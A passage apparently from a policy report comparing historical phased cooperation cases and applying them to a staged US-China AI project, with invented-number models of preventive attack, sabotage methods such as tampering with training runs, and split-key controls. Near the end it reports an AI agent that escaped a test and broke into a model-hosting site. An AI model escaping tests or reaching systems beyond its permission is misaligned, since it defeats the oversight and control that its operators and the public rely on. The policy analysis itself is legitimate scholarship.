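Both sides fell behind or gave the other cause for complaint. Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the administration struggled every year to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. A North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea in 1996, which set back the reactor project, and North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. Workers broke ground for the reactors only in 1997 and poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor was supposed to be almost ready. North Korea also complained that Washington was slow to keep the Framework's promises to lift sanctions and normalise relations.

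In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea had a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea let American inspectors visit in 1999, and they found an unfinished, empty tunnel. The visit worked as a test of that tunnel but provided almost no evidence about the rest of the country. By then North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and nothing at the Yongbyon nuclear complex would have revealed it.

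In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with evidence of the enrichment effort. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. In November the consortium stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted the reactor, extracted plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

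It remains uncertain how far North Korea's enrichment work had gone in 2002, and American intelligence officials later expressed less confidence about its scale. There is no longer serious doubt that the work was real, because in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

Some critics conclude that North Korea was never a reliable partner and that the Framework only rewarded it for waiting. Defenders reply that it may have turned to enrichment as insurance when the Americans fell behind on their own promises. The known facts fit both accounts, as the earlier analysis of a secret project would suggest. The defenders have a stronger case about what came next. Enrichment was years from producing a bomb, whereas the frozen fuel could yield several within a year, and stopping the oil removed North Korea's main reason to leave that fuel alone. Continuing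 to aid a partner caught cheating would have been hard to justify in Congress and might have invited more cheating. Still, keeping the freeze in place while the two sides fought over enrichment would have been safer than ending the whole agreement at once.

### From Apollo-Soyuz to the space station

In September 1963 Kennedy suggested a joint American and Soviet flight to the Moon, but it never took place. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed on a much smaller joint mission, and on 17 July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in orbit. The crews visited each other's cabins over about two days.

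The project tested whether engineers from two secretive programmes could work together. The engineers designed a docking mechanism in which either craft could take the active role, and the American crew visited the Soviet launch site at Baikonur before the flight. Neither side gave up anything that mattered to its security. The project succeeded, but it did not lead to a second stage. Plans to dock a Space Shuttle with a Soviet station faded as relations worsened, and in 1982 President Reagan let the space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. A successful first step does not keep cooperation going if neither government needs the next one.

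That changed when the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had a working space station, Mir, but little money. The United States wanted experience with long spaceflights and did not want Russian rocket engineers to sell their skills to hostile states. In June 1992 the two governments planned to fly one cosmonaut on a Shuttle, have one American stay on Mir and dock a Shuttle with the station once. In 1993 they expanded this plan into a programme that NASA called Phase One, to prepare for a joint station, and the United States agreed to pay Russia about $400 million.

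The early stages were designed to resemble the final task. A cosmonaut flew on a Shuttle in February 1994. A year later a Shuttle came within about 11 metres of Mir without docking, and in June 1995 one docked. By the time the programme ended in June 1998, Shuttles had docked nine times and seven Americans had lived on Mir.

The most informative tests were unplanned. In February 1997 a fire broke out on Mir while an American was aboard. In June a cargo ship hit the station and punctured one of its modules while another American was aboard. Members of Congress called for NASA to bring its astronauts home for good, but NASA reviewed the risks and sent two more astronauts. Each side learned more from these accidents about how the other behaved under pressure than it would have from several uneventful years.

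#### A station that neither side can easily leave

The International Space Station made the United States and Russia depend on each other. The first module, Zarya, which a Russian company built and the United States paid for, reached orbit in November 1998. The next Russian module, Zvezda, launched in July 2000, about two years late, because the Russian government had not provided the money. NASA had developed a substitute in case Zvezda never came. By late 2025, crews had lived on the station continuously for 25 years.

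Russian engines kept the station from sinking into the atmosphere, while American solar panels supplied most of its power. For more than two years after the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, only Russian Soyuz capsules could carry crews to the station. The same was true from the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until an American company began flying astronauts there in 2020.

This dependence outlasted the good relations that had produced it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. After the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the head of Russia's space agency announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

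Partners in the International Space Station have unusually little to gain by leaving compared with what they would lose. A government that left could take almost nothing of use, because a module detached from the rest is worth little, and it would lose its only place in orbit for a crew. The benefits come from operating the station, so no partner can take them all at once. The United States has since reduced its dependence on Russia by using American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, and each such reduction makes leaving a little easier.

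But the rivalry had largely ended by the time the important commitments began. In Phase One, the United States worked with a Russia that was short of money and, for the time being, friendly. The case is good evidence that entanglement can survive renewed hostility, but not that hostile governments would agree to it in the first place.

### Comparing the four

| Case | First step | What each side could observe | Speed | Outcome |
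|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1963 | Small: a speech and a conditional, reversible pledge | Atmospheric tests well, underground tests poorly | Eight weeks to a treaty | A lasting partial ban, and no total ban in force |
| Argentina and Brazil | Very small: a declaration and a working group | Known plants during visits, and all declared materials after 1991 | Under six years from declaration to inspection agency | Lasting mutual inspection |
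| United States and North Korea | Large: a frozen programme in return for oil and a promise of reactors | The frozen plants very well, secret enrichment hardly at all | Eight years without reaching the second stage | Collapse, then a nuclear test |
| United States and Russia in space | Small: one docking lasting about two days | Nearly everything that mattered to the joint work | 23 years from the first docking to the first station module, with a gap of about 17 years in cooperation | A station in use for decades |

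The size of the first step does not explain the outcomes by itself. The only case that began with a large step failed, but Washington chose that step because the alternative might have been war. A smaller step such as a working group would not have stopped North Korea from extracting plutonium that summer.

How well each side could observe the other fits the outcomes better. The test ban held where each side could monitor the other without permission, and its negotiators left out the tests they could not monitor. Argentina and Brazil instead agreed on general aims before inspections, which was safe because neither seems to have been hiding a weapons programme that the other needed to fear. In North Korea, inspectors saw everything at one site, but the violation happened at another.

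The effect of speed is harder to judge. The 1963 exchange was fast because both leaders already wanted the treaty, and the North Korean one was slow partly because many in Congress opposed the deal. But the delays also did harm, because by 2002 North Korea had received oil for eight years and had little reason to believe the reactors would ever come, so the promised later stages did little to restrain it.

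Ties outside the agreement may also have helped. Argentina and Brazil were building a common market at the same time, and the United States and Russia were sharing a space station that both needed every day. The United States and North Korea had almost no other dealings to lose.

Four cases support only modest conclusions. If three of the four count as successes, the true success rate could lie anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent, even if they were a random sample of such attempts. They were not, because all four are build-ups that began, and governments presumably start with the partners and subjects that look most promising.

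Attempts that never began are harder to find, but at least one resembles the present problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of dangerous nuclear activities in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither country would accept the other's order of steps, and each went on to build an arsenal.

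The Baruch Plan is also the only one of these examples in which the partners would have shared something that promised decisive power to whoever seized it. Argentina and Brazil showed each other their enrichment plants without handing over the designs. The United States offered North Korea reactors chosen because they were poor sources of bomb material, and a space station would not have helped any government conquer another. A partner who betrayed one of these other arrangements could gain years on a weapons programme or escape an obligation, but could not seize the joint product and use it to dominate the others.

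## Protecting the project from preventive attack while it grows

A government that cannot steal a joint AI system may still decide to destroy it. The attacker might be a partner that fears the other will take over the laboratory, or a country that was not invited to join. As is usual in preventive war, it would attack because fighting now looks better than the terms it expects later. A phased build-up affects the partner and the outsider differently because only the partner has anything of its own inside the project.

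### When an attack pays

A simple condition illustrates the choice. A state gains by attacking the project when

p · h · L > c + s.

- p is the chance that the attack stops the project.
- h is the chance that the project's owners will otherwise shut the state out.
- L is what the state loses if they do.
- c is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.
- s is the state's own stake in the project, which the attack would destroy.

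The left side is the loss the attacker can expect to avoid, and the right side is the loss it incurs by attacking. The table applies the condition to a partner at three stages of a project, with L at 100 and c at 20. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | p | h | s | Loss averted (p·h·L) | Cost (c + s) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 16 | 22 | No |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 35 | 30 | Yes |
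| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 70 | No |

In stage 1 the project is a pilot in one or two buildings. An attack would probably stop it, but the partner has little to fear from the project yet. By stage 5 it has spread over many sites, and an attack would also wreck the partner's own chips and research. The window of vulnerability comes in between, whenever the project is powerful enough to frighten the partner but the partner still has little of its own at stake.

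With fairly small changes, the attack at stage 3 would no longer be worthwhile. Any one of these would be enough: the partner's stake is above 15, its chance of losing access is below about 43 per cent, the attack's chance of success is below 60 per cent, or the cost of attacking is above 25.

A partner who can foresee stage 3 may strike before it. Setting h at 0.2 in stage 1 assumes that the partner judges the project as it stands. If it learns from a published timetable that the risk will reach 0.5, it should use 0.5 from the beginning. By attacking in stage 1, it would then lose 22 to avert a loss of 40, a net gain of 18, whereas attacking in stage 3 would gain only 5. The partner would do best to attack while the project still looks harmless. To prevent this through stakes alone, the partners would have to begin with a stake above 20 instead of 2, which is too high to count as starting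 small. Alternatively, they could convince each other at the outset that the eventual risk of losing access is below about 27 per cent.

### Why small steps can keep the peace

The best argument for phasing is that no single step is worth a war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that divide a territory each year. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The land a state holds this year makes it stronger next year, so each concession lets the other state demand more. One might therefore expect the state losing ground to fight at once.

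Fearon proved that land transfers that shift military power do not lead to war, provided that the states can divide the land as finely as they like, neither enjoys gambling, and a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. One state can then always make a demand small enough that the other would rather accept it and have another year of peace than go to war. The border moves in small steps, a pattern known as salami tactics.

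The earlier example of A and B shows how much the size of the step matters. B attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 60 to 30 per cent in a single year. If the same fall took six years, at five percentage points a year, A could give B 100 in the first year, five less each year until the payment reached 75 in the sixth, and 25 a year after that. That stream is worth 550 to B, as much as a war, and it leaves A with 450 instead of the 350 it could expect from fighting. Neither state would gain by attacking at any point.

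A joint project that grows in similar slices would spread its effect on the balance of power over many years. The partners' stakes would accumulate as it grew, so the loss from the attack in stage 5 is 70 instead of 22.

Slow growth also gives a worried state time to find out what its rival wants. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, used Britain in the 1930s as his example of a declining state unsure how far a rising one meant to go. Such a state would rather appease a rival with limited aims and fight one with unlimited aims. If it is going to fight, it would rather do so before it grows weaker.

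The value of waiting therefore depends on how much the state expects to learn. Suppose the partner in the table thinks it is equally likely to keep or lose its access, and expects to know which by stage 3. If it waits, half the time it learns that it is safe and does nothing. The other half, it attacks, giving up 30 to avert a loss of 70. Ignoring the delay, waiting is worth 20 on average, slightly more than the 18 it would gain by striking in stage 1. If it expects to learn nothing, waiting to attack in stage 3 is worth only 5. Early stages in which each government learns how the other will treat it later can therefore prevent an early attack, but they only postpone the danger if a government learns that it will be treated badly.

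### Why small steps can also invite an attack

Fearon identified two exceptions that matter a great deal for AI. One is a jump in power. If a small strip of land includes a mountain pass or a position like the Golan Heights, yielding it sharply lowers a state's chance of winning a war, so the state may prefer to fight before giving up anything. A joint project could have such jumps, for instance when a partner receives a full copy of the model weights, or when the laboratory builds a system that can do most of the research on its successor. Dividing the budget into equal parts does not prevent a jump if one part pays for that system.

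The other exception arises when the parties cannot make the steps as small as they like. However small the minimum step is, a state that cares enough about the future may fight to avoid it, because the loss of strength is permanent. In the example, a B with a 60 per cent chance of winning can tolerate a fall of five points in the next year if its discount factor is 0.9, but only about 2.2 points at 0.95 and about 0.4 at 0.99. Patient governments are the most likely to see a modest stage as the start of an unacceptable trend.

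Even where gradual change avoids war, it may not protect the weaker side. Fearon found that when small gains in resources bring large gains in strength, the state that starts ahead can peacefully take almost everything from the other, a little at a time. A small lead in AI might work this way if AI systems speed up the building of better ones. In Fearon's model, the weaker state gives in at every step because war would be even worse for it, but a real government that saw where the steps were leading might gamble on war. A timetable is therefore reassuring only if both partners can accept where it ends.

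A longer build-up also leaves more time for an attack. Suppose the exposed stages carry a 5 per cent chance of attack each year. The total chance is about 10 per cent if they last two years and about 34 per cent if they last eight. A faster build-up that doubled the yearly risk but exposed the project for only one year would be much safer than the eight-year one.

This conflicts with screening, which requires stakes to rise slowly. The partners can ease the conflict by letting shared stakes grow faster than capability. The pace limit applies only to the prize for betrayal, so they can put in deposits, along with chips that the host cannot use, before they add the dangerous capabilities. If the partner in the table had a stake of 20 by stage 3, it would lose 40 by attacking to avert a loss of 35.

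Researchers disagree about whether slow progress in AI is calming. Sarah Kreps, in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the worst danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps, which he thinks will calm leaders because no single moment will offer anyone lasting dominance.

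Mazarr's argument applies better to states that can watch the steps. A partner with staff in the laboratory would see most of them. An outsider would have to rely on satellites, spies and press releases, so its situation would probably be closer to Kreps's period of ambiguity.

### Whether sabotage would work

These arguments depend on whether anyone could stop a large AI project and how much a state would lose by falling behind. The best-known claim about both is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival with a vastly stronger system could threaten its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of the system. They therefore think states will disable threatening projects before it is too late, and that this prospect will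 discourage any state from bidding for sole control. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage by cyberattack, by tampering with a model in training and, in more extreme cases, by destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it.

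If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a laboratory that includes both the United States and China has a large advantage over a national one, because the two states best able to sabotage it are members. But that advantage arrives late, because for most of the build-up each government would still have its own projects and worry about the other's.

Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage is neither credible nor safe. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and governments would have no obvious threshold for acting. A state might also finish its project before anyone attacked. Each side would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and would be strongly tempted to act on a false sign.

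Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Hardening a joint laboratory against hackers could therefore push a desperate attacker towards violence, although the much graver consequences would probably deter most states.

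The size of the loss is also in dispute. Fearon's doubts about whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent are a reason to lower L. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note another, that spying could quickly erode any lead. They also see reasons to doubt that states would strike, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

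Even so, Rendall and colleagues think a state might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

The results in the table depend on how these disagreements are resolved. An attack at stage 3 would not be worthwhile if its chance of success were only 30 per cent, since it would avert 15 instead of 35, or if the loss were 50 instead of 100. If the loss were 200, an attack would be worthwhile as early as stage 1, averting 32 at a cost of 22. Anyone who accepts the critics' case on either sabotage or the value of a lead should see phasing as fairly safe, but anyone who rejects it on both should not rely on phasing alone.

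A joint project may be easier to stop than the whole national industries in the critics' argument. A pilot laboratory has few sites, and merging leading companies would concentrate work that is now spread out. Keeping working copies of the weights in a few guarded buildings, as advised earlier, protects them from theft but makes sabotage easier. The partners can reduce this risk by spreading the chips over more sites and keeping encrypted backups elsewhere, so that an attack on one building sets them back weeks instead of years. Like almost everyone else, they would still be vulnerable to disruption in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

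Estimates of how likely an attack is rely on expert judgement, because nobody has yet started a war over AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would tempt a state to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and puts the probability of war as low, but finds that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

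For a joint project, that finding suggests that the likely attacker is a partner who has already left with the best model and wants to stop the other from catching up. Preventing members from leaving with the weights therefore also makes an attack less likely.

The risk can change quickly because it depends on what leaders believe. Mazarr reports that neither government now seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, but he accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same projects and disagree about who is ahead. A phased build-up should be able to survive a year in which one partner becomes much more alarmed than when it signed.

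### Reassuring a partner who fears losing access

Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Kreps, divides the ways of averting a preventive attack into three. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make the status quo attractive enough that nobody wants to attack. He warns that these methods can work against each other, because a project that nobody can stop reassures a rival less than a vulnerable one.

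A joint project can offer its members a way around this trade-off. If running the model requires both governments' parts of the key, either government can stop it by withholding its part. This gives a frightened partner a legal way to halt the project without destroying anything or provoking a war. The partners can make their defences against outsiders as strong as they like, since a member does not need to break through them to stop the project.

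The arrangement has two weaknesses. A partner could threaten to stop the project whenever it wanted a concession, so the treaty should limit how long one side can suspend work without giving evidence. The switch also has no effect on copies outside the project. If the host of a data centre secretly copies the weights, the other partner may conclude that only an attack will stop the host.

The partner's stake deters an attack only to the extent that the partner would lose it by attacking. A missile strike on a joint site would destroy the chips that a government owns there, but a cyberattack that corrupted a training run would leave both the chips and the government's researchers unharmed. A deposit that the partner forfeits for any proven sabotage covers more cases. The partners should therefore check the stake against each kind of attack, particularly those that cost the attacker little.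 Mueller notes that a state has little reason to refrain from an attack that costs it almost nothing, even if the attack is very unlikely to succeed. A covert operation with a 30 per cent chance of success, a cost of 5 and no effect on the partner's stake would avert an expected loss of 15 at stage 3, three times its cost.

Reassurance has to cover what a partner would do once it was far stronger, and past good behaviour is weak evidence of that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. It finds that money already spent, or paid in instalments whatever happens, does little to reassure them. An aggressive state, like the traitor in the earlier token example, gains more from being trusted than a restrained state does, so it will pay as much and wait until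 it is far stronger.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about penalties that depend on a state's later conduct. Breaking a public promise would damage a state's reputation, but a state that dominated the world might not care what others thought. A state could also place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word, but it might gain more from the betrayal than it lost. The strongest reassurance would make betrayal impossible, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody can yet build systems that reliably refuse such requests, or prove to a rival that no other systems exist. Patell and Guest also warn that the inventions of a well-behaved system could still be used as weapons.

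They stress that leaders change too. A ten-year build-up would span at least two American presidential elections, so a partner cannot rely on the intentions of the president who signed the agreement. It would have more reason to trust arrangements that work whoever is president, such as a split key or a second complete site on its own territory.

The task may be easier than this suggests, because rivals are not certain that the project would lead to their destruction. Patell and Guest say an adversary may doubt three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on the way to one, and that it would use it to destroy the adversary. If a partner gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be one in eight. At stage 3, an attack would then avert an expected loss of about 9, far below its cost of 30. Restraint also needs to be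 credible only until the balance changes, for example when the other state catches up. In a phased project, each stage can give the weaker partner more of the capability it would otherwise have to trust the stronger one with.

### States outside the project

An outsider has no stake in the project, however long the build-up lasts. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory with two members, which leaves out Russia, India and every European country. Several of these countries have nuclear weapons. Merging the two leading AI efforts would also make it harder for any outsider to keep up alone.

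In the next table, L and c are unchanged, s is zero, and the risk of being left behind rises as the project grows.

| Stage | p | h | Loss averted (p·h·L) | Cost (c) | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 49 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36 | 20 | Yes |

The window closed for a partner by stage 5, but it stays open for an outsider, so a longer build-up gives the outsider more time to act. An outsider that foresaw stage 3 would attack even earlier, since a risk of 0.7 in stage 1 would make the attack avert 56.

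The members could try to deter outsiders by threatening joint retaliation. Few states would openly attack a project that belonged to both the United States and China. The threat is weaker against covert attacks, because the members must first work out who was responsible. If an attacker loses 5 by carrying out the operation and another 100 if the members retaliate, its expected loss is 5 plus 100 times the chance that they identify it. At stage 3 that chance would have to exceed 44 per cent for the attacker to expect to lose more than it gains. Mueller considers it unequivocally worthwhile to be able to trace attacks, because this ability makes no other state less safe. The partners could build a joint team to investigate sabotage before they have any model worth attacking.

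Retaliation alone would leave outsiders afraid and looking for less risky ways to attack, so the members should also give them less to fear. The members could offer them admission, access or guarantees.

**Admission** gives a state a stake in the project and a say in what the project does. If an outsider joined with a stake of 10 and its risk of being left behind fell to 0.3, an attack in stage 3 would spare it a loss of 21 but cause it a loss of 30. However, each new member might also steal from the project, so the existing members would have to screen it as they screened each other and start it with a small stake, like the partner's in stage 1. Admission is probably best reserved for the few states that could seriously damage the project.

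Admitting even a few outside states might help. Mueller suggests that a multinational project without China might still reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders expected America's allies to moderate American conduct. Similarly, a US–China project could admit one or two states that other outsiders trust, so that they can watch the two larger members.

**Access** means using the finished models without helping to build them or holding their weights. It reduces the loss from staying outside, and it gives outsiders something to lose because the members can withdraw it after an attack. If access cut the loss from 100 to 25, an attack at stage 3 would avert a loss of only about 12, while the attacker would lose 20 plus the value of its access. Mueller observes that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and a service fits that description better than a single payment.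 Outsiders would still need enough chips to use the models at a useful scale. They would also have to believe that the members would not cut them off over an unrelated dispute, so the rules for suspending access should be public.

**Guarantees** are promises not to use the project against outsiders. Suppose a guarantee, if kept, would cut the loss from 100 to 20. At stage 3, an outsider would refrain from attacking only if it thought the members were at least 74 per cent likely to keep the guarantee. Two governments that had just acquired an unmatched advantage would find it hard to make a declaration that credible.

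The rivalry between the members may protect outsiders more than the members' promises do. If neither can run the model without the other, neither can use it alone to coerce a third country, and each has some reason to object if the other tries. Outsiders would still not be protected if the two acted together. Inspectors from outside states could check that the split key worked and see in general terms what the members used the model for. This would expose some secrets, but far fewer than handing over the weights would.

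Another objection is that such offers reward threats. A state might hint at sabotage to get better terms, and others would do the same if it worked. The members can limit this by publishing the same conditions for everyone, such as opening large computing sites to inspection and renouncing attacks on AI facilities, and by refusing to improve the terms for a state that threatens them.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI development and invest heavily in resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also gives resilience priority over winning the race or slowing it down. Both recommendations would suit a joint project and remain useful if it failed, since better-protected power grids and networks help a country whoever builds the strongest AI. By sharing some of these defences, the members could make outsiders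 less afraid of the project without making them much better able to attack it.

The timing of the offers matters as much as their content. In the table, an outsider that judges the project by its present size has no reason to attack in stage 1, but an outsider that expects to be excluded has a strong reason. The members should therefore publish the terms for admission, access and guarantees when they announce the project, before outsiders take their silence as a sign of exclusion.

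## A staged plan for a joint US-China AI project

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had held official talks on AI and promised each other a channel for reporting AI accidents. They had no joint laboratory, no shared computers and no agreed limits on what either could build. Any phased build-up would have to start from that point.

### Where the two governments stand

After a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the Geneva discussion drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

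Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had held a first session by late September, just before the presidents met in Washington. At that summit, the leaders agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold another exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

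On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides also expected to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. No separate meeting of officials appears in news coverage up to the end of the month, so the leaders' meeting may have been the promised exchange.

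Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement appears in no written statement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In mid-November it was also still unclear what would count as an incident for the incident channel and who would answer at each end.

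Other policies are pulling the two countries apart. In late October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, it will soon become clear whether the AI talks can survive a trade dispute.

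### Proposals for the first steps

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay modest. Technical experts from each government would regularly share how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side's actions would depend on the other's, an approach they call "parallel," borrowing the term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, since each side would have kept that policy anyway. They think red lines might come eventually, once the exchanges have restored some trust. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda.

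In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests beginning with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a formal crisis channel. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare testing methods and ways of reporting incidents. She thinks the clearest opportunity for early cooperation is preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists, though it may be easiest to show goodwill on subjects such as child protection. She also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington has not followed that advice, since it announced its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

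Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more ambitious. The think tank published it before the September talks and argued that the two governments need a shared interest rather than mutual trust. American officials fear AI that escapes human control, and a rogue system that spread chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The report proposes:

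- an emergency line;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development;
- a working group on how to slow it;
- a declaration that both countries will publish their research on keeping AI under control;
- a joint statement by the presidents.

The definition takes up a Chinese demand. In a post, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, had asked Washington to separate real security threats from technological competition and to show that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met much of the second demand. For example, an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

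These proposals differ mainly over whether one government's actions should depend on the other's. If they don't, as MacCarthy and Schonander prefer, neither side can be cheated, and the talks are likely to survive a year of poor relations. Officials can learn to work together through such an exchange, but it can't screen for trustworthiness, because neither side has promised anything.

Publishing safety research is similar. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing unilaterally, since Chinese developers who used the research would build safer models. If a government would publish anyway, publishing doesn't show good faith. Publishing is still a sensible early step, because neither side has a reason to back out.

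### A staged route to a halt

The most detailed staged proposal leads somewhere other than a joint laboratory. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) until researchers know how to make it safe. An appendix to their draft agreement describes six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

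1. The two presidents issue a joint declaration that includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials open secure channels. Each government confidentially reports its most consequential AI systems once a year, leaving out weights and algorithms, and gives notice of very large training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and practise verifying them.
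4. The full agreement takes effect. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also bans research that would make AI more capable.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the remaining safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The limit in the fourth stage is strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow.

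This route leaves far less to steal than a joint laboratory would, because the draft gives no country access to a model that another has trained. Cheating can instead give either side a secret lead, and the main defence against that is chip tracking and inspection.

The draft also requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. By the earlier test, that is a very large forfeitable stake. Enforcing the forfeit would be difficult, though, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that let each country shut down the other's clusters, but their draft doesn't include them.

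Another clause would be dangerous in a joint project. It lets a party, as a last resort, sabotage or even bomb the facilities of anyone building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. This is meant to deter cheating by making an attack less risky for the attacker. In a joint laboratory, it would give a partner that feared losing access a legal pretext to attack whenever it could accuse the other of cheating.

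Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now, but say the conditions for lifting the halt may include a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution. Their first three stages would also suit partners who hoped to build a joint laboratory, since a halt and a joint laboratory both need chip tracking, secure channels and tested inspections.

### Five stages towards a joint laboratory

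This plan is an example, and no government has proposed it. It begins with the channel the two governments have already agreed on and ends with something like the laboratory Goldstein and Salib describe.

| Stage | What each side exposes | What the stage tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | Facts about its own accidents | Whether officials answer quickly and truthfully |
| 2. Mutual testing of released models | Its test methods, and weaknesses in its models | Whether the two sides' testers reach the same results and report bad ones |
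| 3. Joint safety research on small shared compute | Some researchers' knowledge and a few hundred chips | Whether staff can share a site, and whether sensors show what the chips are doing |
| 4. Monitored joint training run below the frontier | Training methods, guarded weights, and chips on the other's territory | Whether the weights stay where they are, and whether inspectors find planted violations elsewhere |
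| 5. Pooled frontier project | Its best algorithms, researchers and models | Whether either side runs a secret parallel project |

**Incident channel.** The value of a channel depends on how each side uses it when an incident embarrasses that side. In July an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Xiao says a Chinese open-source model helped contain it. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. The partners can rehearse with invented incidents, then check later whether each side reported its real ones.

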